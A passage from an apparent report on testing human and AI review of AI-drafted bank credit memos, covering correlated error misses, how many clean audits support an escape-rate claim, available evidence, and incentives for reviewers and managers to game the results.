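This calculation assumes that the misses are unrelated, but AI checkers tend to miss the same errors as one another, and a person may miss them as well. Suppose a quarter of the errors are hard to find, like the covenant definition. The AI checker misses 10% of ordinary errors and 90% of hard ones, the reviewer misses 50% and 90%, and the committee misses 80% of both. Each control's average is the same as before, but more errors escape:

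| Memos with an error, per 1,000 | If misses are unrelated | Ordinary errors | Hard errors | Ordinary and hard together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the AI draft | 400 | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| After the AI checker | 120 | 30 | 90 | 120 |
| After the reviewer | 72 | 15 | 81 | 96 |
| After the committee | 58 | 12 | 65 | 77 |

The escape rate is now 7.7%, a third higher. The reviewer still misses 60% of all errors, but misses 80% of those the AI checker missed (96 ÷ 120). Using that 80% in the formula gives the right answer. A seeded test of the reviewer should therefore include errors that the AI checker has already missed.

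The formula also assumes that each control searches the whole memo and that someone corrects every error it finds. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated checks on US food benefits in which reviewers looked only at problems that an AI system had flagged. It assumed that the system flags 80% of the errors visible in the case file and that reviewers correct 80% of those. Reviewers therefore correct 64% of the visible errors and 36% escape, whereas the formula would give 4% (0.2 × 0.2). Even if reviewers also searched the rest of the file and caught 80% of the errors there, 20% would escape, because they would still dismiss some correct flags.

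### How many clean audits are enough

A re-audit that finds no errors doesn't prove that none escape. If the escape rate is p, the chance that n randomly chosen memos are all clean is (1 − p)^n. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, the bank needs this chance to be no more than 5%, which means that n must be at least:

ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

For an escape rate of 3%, this is 98.4, so the bank needs 99 clean audits. The table also shows how long the audits would take at 100 minutes a memo, the earlier estimate for checking 50 claims. Searching for omissions would take longer.

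| Claim, with 95% confidence | Clean audits needed | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Escape rate below 10% | 29 | 48 |
| Below 5% | 59 | 98 |
| Below 3% | 99 | 165 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 498 |
| Below 0.85% | About 352 | 587 |

The first four sample sizes are from the OCC handbook, and the last is from Lijo. In Lijo's example, checking a draft is no longer worthwhile when fewer than 0.85% of drafts are faulty.

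A good process can easily fail this test. If the true escape rate is 1%, the chance of 99 clean audits is only 37%. If the audit finds one error among the 99, the bank can claim only that the rate is below about 4.7%, though the error doesn't show that the rate is above 3%. A bank that wants to allow for one error should plan from the start to audit 157 memos.

Any faulty memos the auditor misses weaken the claim further. If the auditor would notice only 70% of faulty memos, 99 clean audits support an upper limit of about 4.3% on the share of memos that are faulty.

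Clean audits of approved memos also don't show that the bank can stop reviewing memos, because reviewers may have corrected the errors before approval. Before dropping the review, the bank would have to audit AI drafts that nobody has corrected. More than a third of the drafts in Luo and colleagues' study contradicted their sources, so credit memos are unlikely to pass such an audit soon, though simpler documents might.

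### Evidence from live financial work

A search found no study in which a bank, auditor, regulator or researcher with no product to sell measured how often people reviewing AI drafts catch errors in live financial work. The search did not cover every audit inspection or regulator's report, so such a study may exist.

The nearest evidence doesn't measure whether the controls work. *From Forecasts to Auditable Reports* (Kim, 2026) describes AI-drafted reports on the risk that a South Korean public institution will have to repay tenants' deposits. Most of the 51 analysts and other professionals who evaluated the reports found them useful and supported a trial. However, the reports used synthetic scenarios, and the ratings don't show whether the readers would have noticed a wrong figure.

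*Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (2025) comes closer to daily work. It graded about 7,000 AI checks of individual fields in 200 applications, and an average of 76% needed no human intervention. That share includes both correct checks and checks with obvious errors, such as a misplaced digit. The figure doesn't show how often staff noticed less obvious mistakes.

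For years, state auditors have re-examined a random sample of the food benefit programme's cases every month and interviewed the recipients again. Their results show how many wrong payments get through, but Chohlas-Wood still had to assume how many errors an AI system and its reviewers would catch.

Surveys can show only what people report about their own checking. For *7 in 10 Finance Teams Say AI Is Faster*, Hebbia, which sells AI software to finance teams, surveyed 510 US finance professionals in April and May 2026. Of these, 59% said they manually verify or recreate AI outputs all or most of the time, and 62% said a human-only audit required by senior leaders adds at least four days to a typical deal. Hebbia did not measure whether the checking found anything.

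### What the results should change

The bank should decide how it will respond before it sees the results, or managers may explain away a bad quarter.

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| Reviewers miss many errors of every type | Give them more time or fewer memos |
| Reviewers miss mainly one type | Require a specific comparison, add a software check or bring in a different expert |
| Corrections arrive after the vote | Move the review deadline earlier |
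| An error in a standard-tier document leads to a large loss | Move that kind of document to the full tier |
| The escape rate stays too high despite these changes | Stop using AI for that kind of document |
| Uncorrected drafts pass the planned number of audits | Review a sample, and start counting again if the model changes |

Before withdrawing AI from a use, the bank should run the same blind re-audit on memos that analysts wrote without it. Suppose AI saves two hours per memo, including review time, but 8% of approved AI memos contain an error, compared with 6% of memos written without AI. Over 100 memos, the bank saves 200 hours and lets through two extra errors. AI is worthwhile only if each extra error costs the bank less than the value of 100 hours of work, a threshold that Lijo calls the break-even defect cost. A mistake on a $20 million loan could easily cost more.

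Measuring such a small difference reliably would take about 2,500 memos of each kind. Most banks can detect only much larger differences, so they also have to consider how serious the errors are.

### Gaming and cost

Reviewers may change their behaviour to suit the test. Briand and colleagues warn that if the bank expects a certain number of corrections per memo, reviewers may be tempted to find just enough to pass. They could also flag everything, so the test needs to include clean memos. Reviewers who recognise a replica could warn their colleagues, so the test manager should vary the errors and send the test memos out at different times.

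Managers have reasons to make reported error rates look lower. From October 2027, US states will have to pay part of the cost of food benefits if their payment error rate is 6% or higher. A state at 6.1% would have a reason to decide borderline cases in its own favor. A lending manager whose bonus depends on the escape rate would have a similar incentive, so someone outside the lending team should choose the sample and rule on disputed findings.

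Early results are safer to use for fixing the process than for ranking reviewers. A reviewer who finds eight of 12 seeded errors may be no better than one who finds six.

Testing need not take much time. Four replicas at 49 minutes each take a reviewer a little over three hours, and the 99 audits come to about two memos a week for a year. A bank can save time by sometimes checking only the covenant ratios, but those checks can't support a claim about the whole memo. A small lender with 20 full-tier memos a year can't reach 99 for almost five years, by which time its staff and AI system will probably have changed. It can instead re-audit all 20 and use replicas to find out which errors its reviewers miss.
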